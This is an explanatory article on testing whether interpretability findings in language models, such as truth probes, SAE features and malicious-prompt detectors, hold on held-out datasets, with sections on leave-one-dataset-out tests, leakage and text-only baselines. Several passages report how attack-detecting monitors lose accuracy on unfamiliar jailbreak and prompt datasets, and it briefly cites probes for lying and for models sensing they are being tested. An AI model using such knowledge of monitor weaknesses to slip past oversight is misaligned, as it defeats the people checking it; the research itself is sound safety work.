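# Testing on held-out tasks whether an internal structure in a language model is general

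## What it means to call an internal structure general

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In language models, they often report that some part of the internal computation represents a concept or carries out a task. Examples include a direction for truth and a small group of components that finds the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers find such a structure on one or a few datasets, but the name they give it, such as "the truth direction", usually implies a much wider scope. A generality claim is the claim that one internal structure does the same job on tasks or datasets beyond those that led to its discovery. Researchers can test this claim by trying the structure on data they did not use to find, fit or choose it.

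### The structures and the usual score

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in this space, and it is also written as a list of numbers. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A subspace is several such lines taken together. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

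A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They collect examples, label each one, record the activations, and fit the probe to the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) describes this as one of the prominent methods for analysing language models. A linear probe computes the score h·θ + β, where h is the activation, θ is a list of fitted weights and β is a constant (notation from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). Because the weights are themselves a direction, researchers can go from training a classifier to claiming that they have found "the" direction for a property.

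A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that is trained without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE feature, which researchers usually name afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The dictionaries are large. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used one with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

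A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between token positions, and the blocks between them, which process each position separately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the common checks on a circuit. The most important one here is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to an activation h to change the model's behaviour, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding v makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered, researchers can use v to influence refusal.

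Probe results are mostly reported as an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For example, if a truth probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in every true-false pair except 0.4 and 0.6. That is three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score above positive ones.

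AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score on a new dataset were higher by 1, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a cut-off at 0.5 would label all four statements true. Such shifts happen easily because many probes output a distance from a boundary rather than a probability, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out. A direction can therefore still separate true from false statements on new data even when the cut-off set on the old data no longer works.

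### Four claims under one word

"General" can mean at least four things. The table sets them out for a probe that someone has fitted to detect harmful requests.

| The structure works on | What changes between fitting and testing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| new examples of one dataset | only which examples | a random fifth of the same collection, kept back |
| new wordings | phrasing or format, with the content kept | the same requests, rewritten as role-play |
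| new datasets | source, and with it topic, style and length | another team's collection of harmful requests |
| different tasks | what the model has to do, or what the probe has to detect | hostile instructions hidden in an e-mail that the model summarises |

For decades, researchers in language processing mostly tested the claim in the top row. They split the available data at random, trained models on one part and tested them on the other, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on generalisation. The review distinguishes six types, including generalisation across tasks, generalisation across domains, and robustness. It covers the behaviour of whole models, but the same types apply to a structure inside a model.

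A structure can be general in the sense of one row and not in the sense of another. A truth probe could carry over from statements about cities to statements about chemistry, all of them short and affirmative, and still fail when "not" is added to the sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) separate two such requirements when they ask what would count as a belief inside a model. Coherence requires, among other things, that a rewording with the same meaning gives the same reading. Uniformity requires that the same decoding scheme works across subject areas. If the model stores truth along one line but flips the sign from one subject to another, they count that as a different scheme. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on cities and 0.05 on chemistry has therefore found something about truth in both subjects but fails uniformity. They also treat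 uniformity as a matter of degree, and a model could track truth well without having a single structure for it.

A structure found in one model may or may not exist in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond: function, position, time of appearance in training, relations to other components, and place in the space of weights. Across nine training runs at each of four model sizes, he found that attention heads that attend to the preceding token appear at very similar points in training, around 1,000 steps, while their position in the network varies more. Trott notes that prompts could be another axis of variation, in addition to the model. Tests across tasks and datasets vary the prompts and keep the model fixed.

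### Readable is not the same as used

Each of the four claims has a weaker and a stronger version. A successful probe shows that a property can be worked out from the activations at some place in the model. To find out whether the model's later computation depends on that information, researchers have to change or delete the structure and measure the output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds this difference into a definition. As Herrmann and Levinstein summarise it, a pattern of activations represents a linguistic property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in the right way for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

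Very small models give unusually clear evidence that a probe can decode information a model doesn't need for its task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Everything relevant about such a string can be computed, including its depth (how many brackets are open) and the position of the opener that must close next. Probes recovered depth from the activations. On the harder versions of the task, their predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true values, but deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 0.014.

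The depth probes also kept a positive correlation on strings whose length or nesting fell outside the usual range. So a probe can read a property well beyond the original data even when the model doesn't need that property. The model may still use it, though. Further interventions in the same study indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends.

The separation is less clear in a full-sized language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and broke its direction down into SAE features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the model's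 answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The order was the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features was much narrower.

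A probe can also fail on activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations flips the predicted count, although probes recover little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that part of a network does not affect the output.

Published papers often blur these distinctions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new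 kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That count treats verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, which the original writers may not have intended, so it measures loose language more than wrong findings.

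Which version of generality someone needs depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a merely correlated signal may be acceptable if the correlation holds on the data where the probe will run. Such a signal is enough for a monitor that only has to raise a flag, but explaining how the model does something requires more than a correlation.

### Why a random split cannot support the wider claims

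Suppose a team has 1,000 harmful prompts, all one-line commands from a single collection, and 1,000 harmless ones, all from office e-mail. It holds out a random 400 for testing, and in those, as in training, every command is harmful and every e-mail is harmless. A probe that responds only to the one-line command format would get an AUROC of 1 on the test, and so would a probe that responds to harm. The team therefore can't tell from the test which kind of probe it has, and more prompts from the same two sources would not help.

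If the formats are swapped, the harmful prompt might be an e-mail asking for help with forging a signature, and the harmless one a one-line command to list ways of storing firewood. The harm probe still scores 1, but the format probe scores 0. If all the new prompts are e-mails, the format probe gives every prompt the same output and scores 0.5. Format is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in particular datasets but isn't the property of interest. A text classifier with no access to the model could use this cue equally well, so probe results need to be compared with a text-only baseline.

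Real benchmarks come close to this. Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts for detecting attacks on language models. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier using SAE features identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe for malicious prompts reached an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary random splits, but 0.912 in a leave-one-dataset-out test, which keeps each whole dataset out of training in turn.

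That is still far above chance, so the probe had learned more than which source each prompt came from. Some of the loss may also come from the difficulty of unfamiliar kinds of attack. A weighted gap of 12.5 percentage points remained even on datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, so single-class datasets were only part of the problem, and balancing the labels within each source does not make a random split safe.

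### Keep the mechanism, break the shortcuts

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly about studying how models develop during training, argues that if an interpretation identifies a real mechanism, it should still predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. It warns that researchers risk an illusion of understanding when they validate an explanation only on the distribution they derived it from.

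Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arrive at the same requirement using a toy example. A model translates English into Spanish, and one neuron (a single number in the activation) makes it choose the masculine article *el*. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" therefore fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model is biased. Telling them apart requires a sentence that breaks the pattern, such as one about a woman who is a doctor.

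For some concepts, no usable test sentence separates the concept from similar ones. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that truth probes need settled, unambiguous facts for training and testing, and that on such facts "true" coincides with "true and easily verifiable online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners". A truth probe can therefore pass on many new datasets and still be tracking one of these other properties, because all the usable datasets share the coincidence.

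The other half of the condition is that the shift should preserve the mechanism. If the model can no longer do the task on the new data, a structure's failure there tells us little, so researchers need to record the model's own performance first. Even if the model can still do the task, its internal geometry may have changed. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found that a change in the input distribution rotates the subspace a model actively uses, so an SAE dictionary fitted on the old data no longer lines up with it. They realigned the dictionary using unlabelled activations from the new data, and its causal faithfulness then matched or beat that of every training-based alternative they tried.

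## Deciding what to hold out

A held-out test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works on the fitting data but fails on the test data. Deciding what to hold out therefore means deciding which rival explanations the test should be able to reject. Researchers use at least seven designs, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Design | What stays out of the fitting | What a pass supports | What could still explain a pass |
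|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | a random share of the examples | the structure reads the property in this collection | any cue that runs through the collection |
| Split by entity or template | all examples about certain people, words or sentence frames | the probe did more than memorise those items | the collection's topic, style and labelling habits |
| Held-out transformation | one systematic change, such as negation | the reading survives that change | cues that the change leaves alone |
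| One source, each target in turn | every dataset but one | these two datasets share the structure | cues that the two datasets also share |
| Half the categories | half of the topics or conditions | one boundary serves both halves | a source or format common to both halves |
| Leave one dataset out | one whole dataset | a fit on many sources carries over to another | a closely related dataset among the sources |
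| Leave one category out | every dataset of one kind | the structure extends to a new kind of case | cues common to the whole benchmark |

The order is only rough. A probe fitted on one dataset has far less varied training data than a probe fitted on sixteen, so transfer from a single dataset can be harder than transfer to one dataset left out of a larger set.

Splitting by entity matters because a probe can memorise individual words. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes an early finding by Bisazza and Tump that a probe could predict even a random, meaningless feature of words with high accuracy if the same words occurred in training and test. The remedy is to split the vocabulary before the examples. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does this by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. If the pair "body" and "leg"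 is in the training set, no test pair may contain "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". This method leaves less data because it discards pairs with one word on each side of the split.

The same problem arises when several questions are about the same person. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) studies probes that detect wrong answers, using a question set with several questions on each scientist. For three models, a small neural-network probe scored 0.68 to 0.77 when the folds kept each person's questions together, and 0.86 to 0.90 under ordinary splits. A second detection method gained less than 0.03 from ordinary splits. The ordinary split also used a single test set instead of an average over folds, which may explain some of the probe's larger gain.

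A held-out transformation tests one specific rival explanation. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but keeps nearly all its words. If a probe merely follows the association between "Paris" and "France", it will rank the negated statements backwards and its AUROC will fall towards 0. Other transformations leave the label unchanged. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added a few ordinary typing errors to prompts and tested a linear probe for malicious ones. With the threshold set so that 1% of benign prompts raise an alarm, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts from familiar datasets, and the errors cut that by 12.0 points. On seven datasets left out of the fitting, it caught only 38.9% of clean malicious prompts, even with the threshold reset for each dataset, and the errors cut that by 3.5 points. Changing the source of the prompts therefore lowered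 detection much more than adding typing errors did. On two of the seven datasets the probe caught almost nothing even without errors, so the smaller second loss doesn't mean that it handled errors better there.

Fitting on one source and testing on each target in turn gives a transfer matrix, which can show where a structure stops working. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes for whether an answer is correct transfer well between two collections of maths problems, but not reliably from logical reasoning to maths. This supports a claim about correctness in maths problems, but not about correctness in general. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits a probe on one grammatical phenomenon, such as where words like "any" may appear, tests it on another, such as verb agreement, and compares its accuracy with that of probes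 fitted on shuffled labels. This comparison helps rule out chance, but shuffling also destroys any shortcut in the fitting data, so a probe that relies on a shortcut common to both phenomena would still beat the shuffled probes.

### Two older traditions

Machine-learning researchers have long tested whole models on data from new domains, which they call domain generalization. A domain is a setting that data come from, such as one hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with realistic changes of domain, including tissue images from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 cameras. It distinguishes domain generalization, in which no test domain appears in training, from subpopulation shift, in which every test domain appears in training but in a different proportion. Researchers usually report the average error on the new domains for the first and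 the error on the worst group for the second. Leaving out a dataset tests domain generalization. But a new source is not automatically a hard test, since *WILDS* also lists shifts that caused no appreciable loss of performance, such as those between product categories in sentiment classification.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used the leave-one-out form on seven collections of images, holding out one domain for testing and training on the rest. Training could not use any data from the test domain, even unlabelled examples, because that would make the problem domain adaptation instead. The paper also set out how to choose a method's settings, which will matter below.

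Neuroscientists developed a related test. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys that switched between two contexts with opposite rules, without any signal to mark the switch. They wanted to know whether the brain represented "context" as one variable across different kinds of trial. Suppose there are four conditions, one rewarded and one unrewarded in each context. They would fit a decoder for context on only the two rewarded conditions, then test it on the two unrewarded ones. They call the result cross-condition generalization performance.

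This test is much stricter than ordinary decoding. If the four conditions lie at random places in a high-dimensional space, a linear decoder trained on examples of all four can still separate one context from the other, because a flat boundary can divide so few points in any way. But a boundary fitted only to the rewarded pair has no relation to the unrewarded pair, so it scores at chance there. Bernardi and colleagues found this pattern in neurons in one prefrontal area. Just after an image appeared, ordinary decoding of context was about 0.9 accurate, while generalization across conditions was at chance.

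They also trained a small artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and ordinary decoders recovered all 35 groupings from the network's last hidden layer almost perfectly. Only the two groupings the network was trained on passed the cross-condition test. A researcher who used random splits could have concluded that the network represented 35 variables.

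Researchers can also fit a decoder on half of the categories, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* trained a decoder to distinguish two contexts using blue and green stimuli and tested it on pink and khaki ones, then did the reverse. By the end of the animals' training, context decoding generalized between the two sets of colours. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of the reversal task with nonsense words. They report that the abstract geometry appeared in sessions where a model inferred the rule change from a single error.

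### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin brought the leave-one-out design to probes for malicious prompts. The procedure starts by running each prompt through the model and recording the activation at the last token of the user's message. A logistic regression then learns to separate malicious from benign activations. Two of the 18 datasets had the same objective and identical standing instructions to the model, so Fomin merged the smaller, with 114 prompts, into the larger. Otherwise each would have had a close relative in training whenever it was the test set. With 17 datasets left, the score for dataset i is

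LODO_i = Metric(f_(D∖D_i), D_i)

where LODO stands for leave-one-dataset-out, D is the whole collection, D_i is the dataset left out, and f_(D∖D_i) is a probe fitted on everything except D_i. This takes 17 fits. One AUROC then covers all 105,034 left-out predictions together. The comparison is ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which cuts the mixed collection into five random parts and tests on each part after fitting on the other four.

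| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded values in the last row give 16.9.) The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, but the best and worst differ by nine points when a dataset is left out.

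Datasets with only one class make the shortcut easy, because the source alone determines the label. If every prompt in such a dataset opens with the same line, the probe can learn to put a large weight on that line, but not if the researcher leaves the dataset out of training. In a mixed dataset, recognising the source gives only a base rate, such as 40% malicious. The probe can still learn patterns specific to that source, for instance if its malicious prompts are longer than its benign ones.

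Mixed datasets can therefore still show a gap. The weighted average of 12.5 points covers five of them, whose gaps range from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Fomin excluded a sixth because 95% of its prompts are malicious, and reports an average of 41.1 points with it included. The 41.1 figure can't be an accuracy gap for the main probe, which reached 63.1% on the sixth dataset when that dataset was held out of training, so its gap there is at most 37 points. The 12.5 figure is more credible. Four of the mixed datasets have official test sets, on which accuracy fell by 25.4, 18.0, 2.5 and 1.2 points when the whole dataset was held out of training.

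Single-class datasets also complicate scoring, because AUROC compares positives with negatives and is undefined for a dataset that has only one of them. Researchers can report accuracy at a fixed threshold for each dataset, or pool the predictions from all folds and compute one AUROC, but pooling compares scores from different probes. Suppose one probe gives its held-out positives 0.9 and 0.8 and its negatives 0.7 and 0.6, while another gives its positives 0.4 and 0.3 and its negatives 0.2 and 0.1. Each probe has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled predictions have an AUROC of 0.75, because the second probe's positives rank below the first probe's negatives.

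David and colleagues ran into this when they repeated the design on 29 datasets, 22 of which had a single class. Their linear probe fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to a mean of 0.814 over the seven mixed datasets. A non-linear probe averaged 0.844 on the same seven, but only 0.747 when the team pooled its predictions. All five types of probe they tried flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one entirely benign dataset, an error that the average over mixed datasets leaves out. Fomin is also on this team, so the replication uses more data but is not independent.

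A drop in a leave-one-out test also doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused it. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' skill level from a model's activations on their essays. Over nine collections of essays, mean agreement with human ratings (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.587 with a random split and 0.379 with a collection left out. The lead over a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Five of the nine collections are the only ones in their language, so leaving one of them out removes its language as well as its essay topics and raters, and any of these losses could have caused the drop.

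Leaving out a whole category is meant to be a harsher test still. When Fomin removed all datasets of one kind together, overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points and pooled AUROC by another 2.8. Accuracy barely changed for most categories. It went from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks, but fell from 71.1% to 44.6% on plain harmful requests. Two datasets of harmful requests are very similar in activation space, so when only one was left out, training on the other had kept accuracy up. One dataset's score rose by 9.9 points when the rest of its category was also removed, so the harsher test doesn't always produce a lower score.

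### Which features depended on a single dataset

Fomin's classifier for the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time on SAE features, where guessing gives 5.6%, and 89.1% on raw activations. This shows that the cue exists but not that the malicious-prompt probe uses it. To look for use, Fomin compared the probe's weights before and after leaving each dataset out. For SAE feature j, the coefficient retention is

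r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the feature's weight in the probe fitted on all datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i stays out. Three invented features and three datasets show how it works.

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
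| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.25 |

Feature 1 has the same role whichever dataset is left out. Feature 2 gets most of its weight from dataset B. Feature 3 points towards "malicious" only when dataset C is included. The study's own calculation clips ratios to the range 0 to 2.

With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) counted as shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 flagged features were at least 1.5 times as likely to fire on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a researcher who checked only firing rates would have kept them.

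Low retention shows that a feature depends on a dataset, but that dependence isn't always an artefact. A feature would also lose its weight if it responded to a real kind of attack that appears in only one of the datasets. And because the formula takes the minimum, every added dataset gives a feature another chance to fall below the cut-off. Removing all the flagged features changed the mean AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap.

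Seven standard corrections failed to close the gap. Adversarial training, which penalises representations that let a second network identify the dataset, raised the overall score by 0.4 points, with large swings on individual datasets. Two ways of giving small datasets more weight lowered the score by 1.0 and 0.5 points. Balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8, and balancing the classes made almost no difference. Zeroing the flagged SAE features on Gemma raised the score by 0.7.

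Deleting the 16 directions that best identify the dataset worsened the result by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. Those 16 directions held 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weights, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. The result probably got worse because some of what identifies a dataset also helps to identify an attack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found something similar with image models, where careful ordinary training on the pooled domains matched or beat the specialised methods.

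### How held-out data leaks back in

Even a strict design fails if information about the target reaches the fitting by another route, most obviously through near-duplicates. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) measures these by finding the most similar training example for each test example and averaging the similarities over the test set. Fomin searched for copies across datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates, all shared between purely benign datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin writes, because a prompt that occurs in two datasets stays in training when either one is left out. Here the copies can only have made benign prompts look easier, so the gap should be a little wider without them.

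Leakage can also push a score down. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contains each example twice, once with a conflict between the supplied text and the model's memory and once without. A random split often puts one version in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. With a random split, the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. The leaky scores were therefore unreliable for choosing a layer.

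The other leaks come from choosing a probe's settings. Researchers choose its layer, token position, threshold and sign, and usually a regularisation strength, which limits how large the weights can grow. If they use the target's labels to make any of these choices, the target is no longer held out.

**Layer and position.** Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B. The default combination has a mean accuracy of 80.6% over the 17 left-out datasets. Picking the best combination for each dataset after seeing its score would raise the mean to 85.8% without improving any probe. Fomin did not do this, but did choose the layer for the other three models by its average accuracy on the left-out datasets. A single choice across 17 datasets is less affected by luck than a separate choice for each, and any bias would make the reported gaps too small.

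*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much choosing the probed layer on test data inflates scores in models of brain recordings. Choosing it on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer beat the model's output only when the layer was chosen on test data.

In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on which dataset was left out. Choosing one shared threshold after the fact would have raised F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.793 to 0.848. David and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 when measuring accuracy on left-out datasets, reasoning that tuning it for each dataset would test the probe and a calibrator together. Their detection rates at 1% false alarms do use a threshold tuned for each dataset.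 AUROC needs no threshold, so it can't show whether a monitor would work at the threshold it is deployed with.

Some methods find a direction without determining which end means "true". If researchers flip the direction whenever its AUROC on the held-out dataset is below 0.5, no result can be worse than chance. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a worthless direction would then average about 0.55. Flipping also hides cases where the relation reverses on the held-out dataset, because an AUROC of 0.1 would be reported as 0.9.

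Trying ten regularisation strengths and reporting the one that does best on the target is the same error, but harder to notice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They allow oracle-selection results to be reported if they are labelled as such and the researchers limit how often they consult the target.

### Making every choice inside the training folds

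The remedy is to repeat the held-out test inside the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two ways to do it. The one that takes less compute sets aside part of each training domain and picks the settings that do best on those parts combined. This assumes that the target resembles the training domains. The other leaves out one training domain at a time and tests the settings on that unfamiliar domain. For a probe, the second way works as follows.

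1. Set the target dataset aside, and remove from the rest any duplicates of its examples.
2. For every candidate layer and regularisation strength, fit a probe on all but one of the remaining datasets and score it on that one. Repeat until each remaining dataset has been out once.
3. Keep the layer and strength with the best average score.
4. Set the threshold from the same inner left-out scores, and the sign from the training labels.
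5. Refit on all the remaining datasets and score the target once.

The sequence then starts again for the next target. Scaling and other preprocessing should also happen inside the loop, because an average computed over all the data includes the target. If some datasets have only one class, the inner score has to be accuracy or a pooled AUROC, with the drawbacks described above.

With 17 datasets, five layers and three strengths, each target needs 16 × 15 inner fits and one final fit, which makes 4,097 fits across all 17 targets. About half of these are redundant, because a probe fitted without datasets A and B can help choose settings for A by its score on B, and for B by its score on A. Fitting each of these probes only once reduces the total to 2,057, which is practical for logistic regression on stored activations.

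Simpler held-out tests suit narrower claims. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a model's vocabulary for word categories. It chooses one of three regularisation strengths by three-fold cross-validation within the training words, then refits the probe on all of them and tests it once. The main split can put "dog" and "Dog" on different sides, so the study repeats the analysis with such variants grouped. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, keeping matched pairs together, before testing on its held-out evaluation sets.

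Another option is to use one dataset only for choosing which probes to test further. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, from six training sets and 80 layers, meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A single dataset determined which layer to keep for each training set, and the six selected probes were then tested further. Because that dataset was used for selection, it can't count as evidence of generality. It also came from the same benchmark as some of the training data, so it may have favoured the probes trained on that data.

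A clean selection procedure can still choose a bad layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the generic validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, whose scores there were weak or near chance on most tests. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, chosen on role-play data, and the paper reports the early layers alongside them as controls. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much a probe's success or failure depends on the rule that picked its layer.

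## Measuring what the text alone predicts

A probe can pass a held-out test by using a shortcut that works in both the source and target datasets, so its score needs a text-only baseline. This baseline is a classifier trained on only the wording of the same source examples, with the same labels, and tested on the same target examples. Suppose the probe scores 0.90 on the target. If the text classifier also scores 0.90, the wording was enough to achieve that score, and the probe's transfer provides no additional evidence about the model. If the text classifier scores 0.50, the probe must be using something that this classifier couldn't learn from the wording.

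The text baseline must be trained on the source task and tested on the target task, just as the probe is. In *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), text classifiers trained on statements that compare two numbers reach an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on new statements of the same kind. A text classifier trained on such comparisons scores only 0.49 on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where guessing gives about 0.5. A researcher who compared a transferred probe's 0.97 with the 0.99 rather than the 0.49 would wrongly conclude that the probe adds nothing. Training the baseline on the target task's labels would also be unfair, since the probe wasn't trained on them.

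Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed a related problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which is how to tell whether a probe reads a property from the activations or just learns the task from its training labels. They gave every word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 31, and trained the probe on those labels. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural-network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about the language model.

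*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. A bigger limitation for held-out tests is that a control task measures how much a probe can memorise, but a probe can use a shortcut with very little memorising. The probe that told harmful commands from harmless e-mails by their format could therefore have excellent selectivity.

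### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg turns the comparison with a text classifier into a scale. The floor is the score that some declared set of simple inputs already gives, such as the wording. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe covers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

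The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, for example, uses true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark collected. The floor is 0.49 and the published probes score 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the probes cover (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.48 / 0.51 = 0.94 of the distance from floor to ceiling.

To get the floor, Garg counts the words, word pairs and short runs of characters in each statement and trains several linear and nonlinear classifiers on the counts. Garg then keeps the classifier that does best on validation examples from the source and scores it once on the target. This requires only the original study's inputs, labels and splits, so anyone who has them can compute a floor for a published result without running the language model.

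The 0.94 is approximate. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because the true ceiling can't be estimated here, and setting it too high can only lower a positive result. But a stronger text classifier could raise the floor, so any error in the floor favours the probe. Number comparisons and vocabulary statements also share few words, so a word-counting classifier trained on one learns little that applies to the other. The comparison rules out shortcuts in the wording, but not a subtler cue, such as how familiar a sentence sounds, that activations might encode in both datasets.

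The formula is misleading when the floor is far below chance. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the number words that went with "true" now go with "false". On the same test, the published probes score 0.07 on Llama-2-13B and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B, two older open models from Meta. With a floor of 0, the second probe would get 55% of the headroom, though it is barely better than guessing. Garg reports raw scores in such cases, and they show that the smaller model's probe fails in almost the same way as the text classifier.

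### Four published claims

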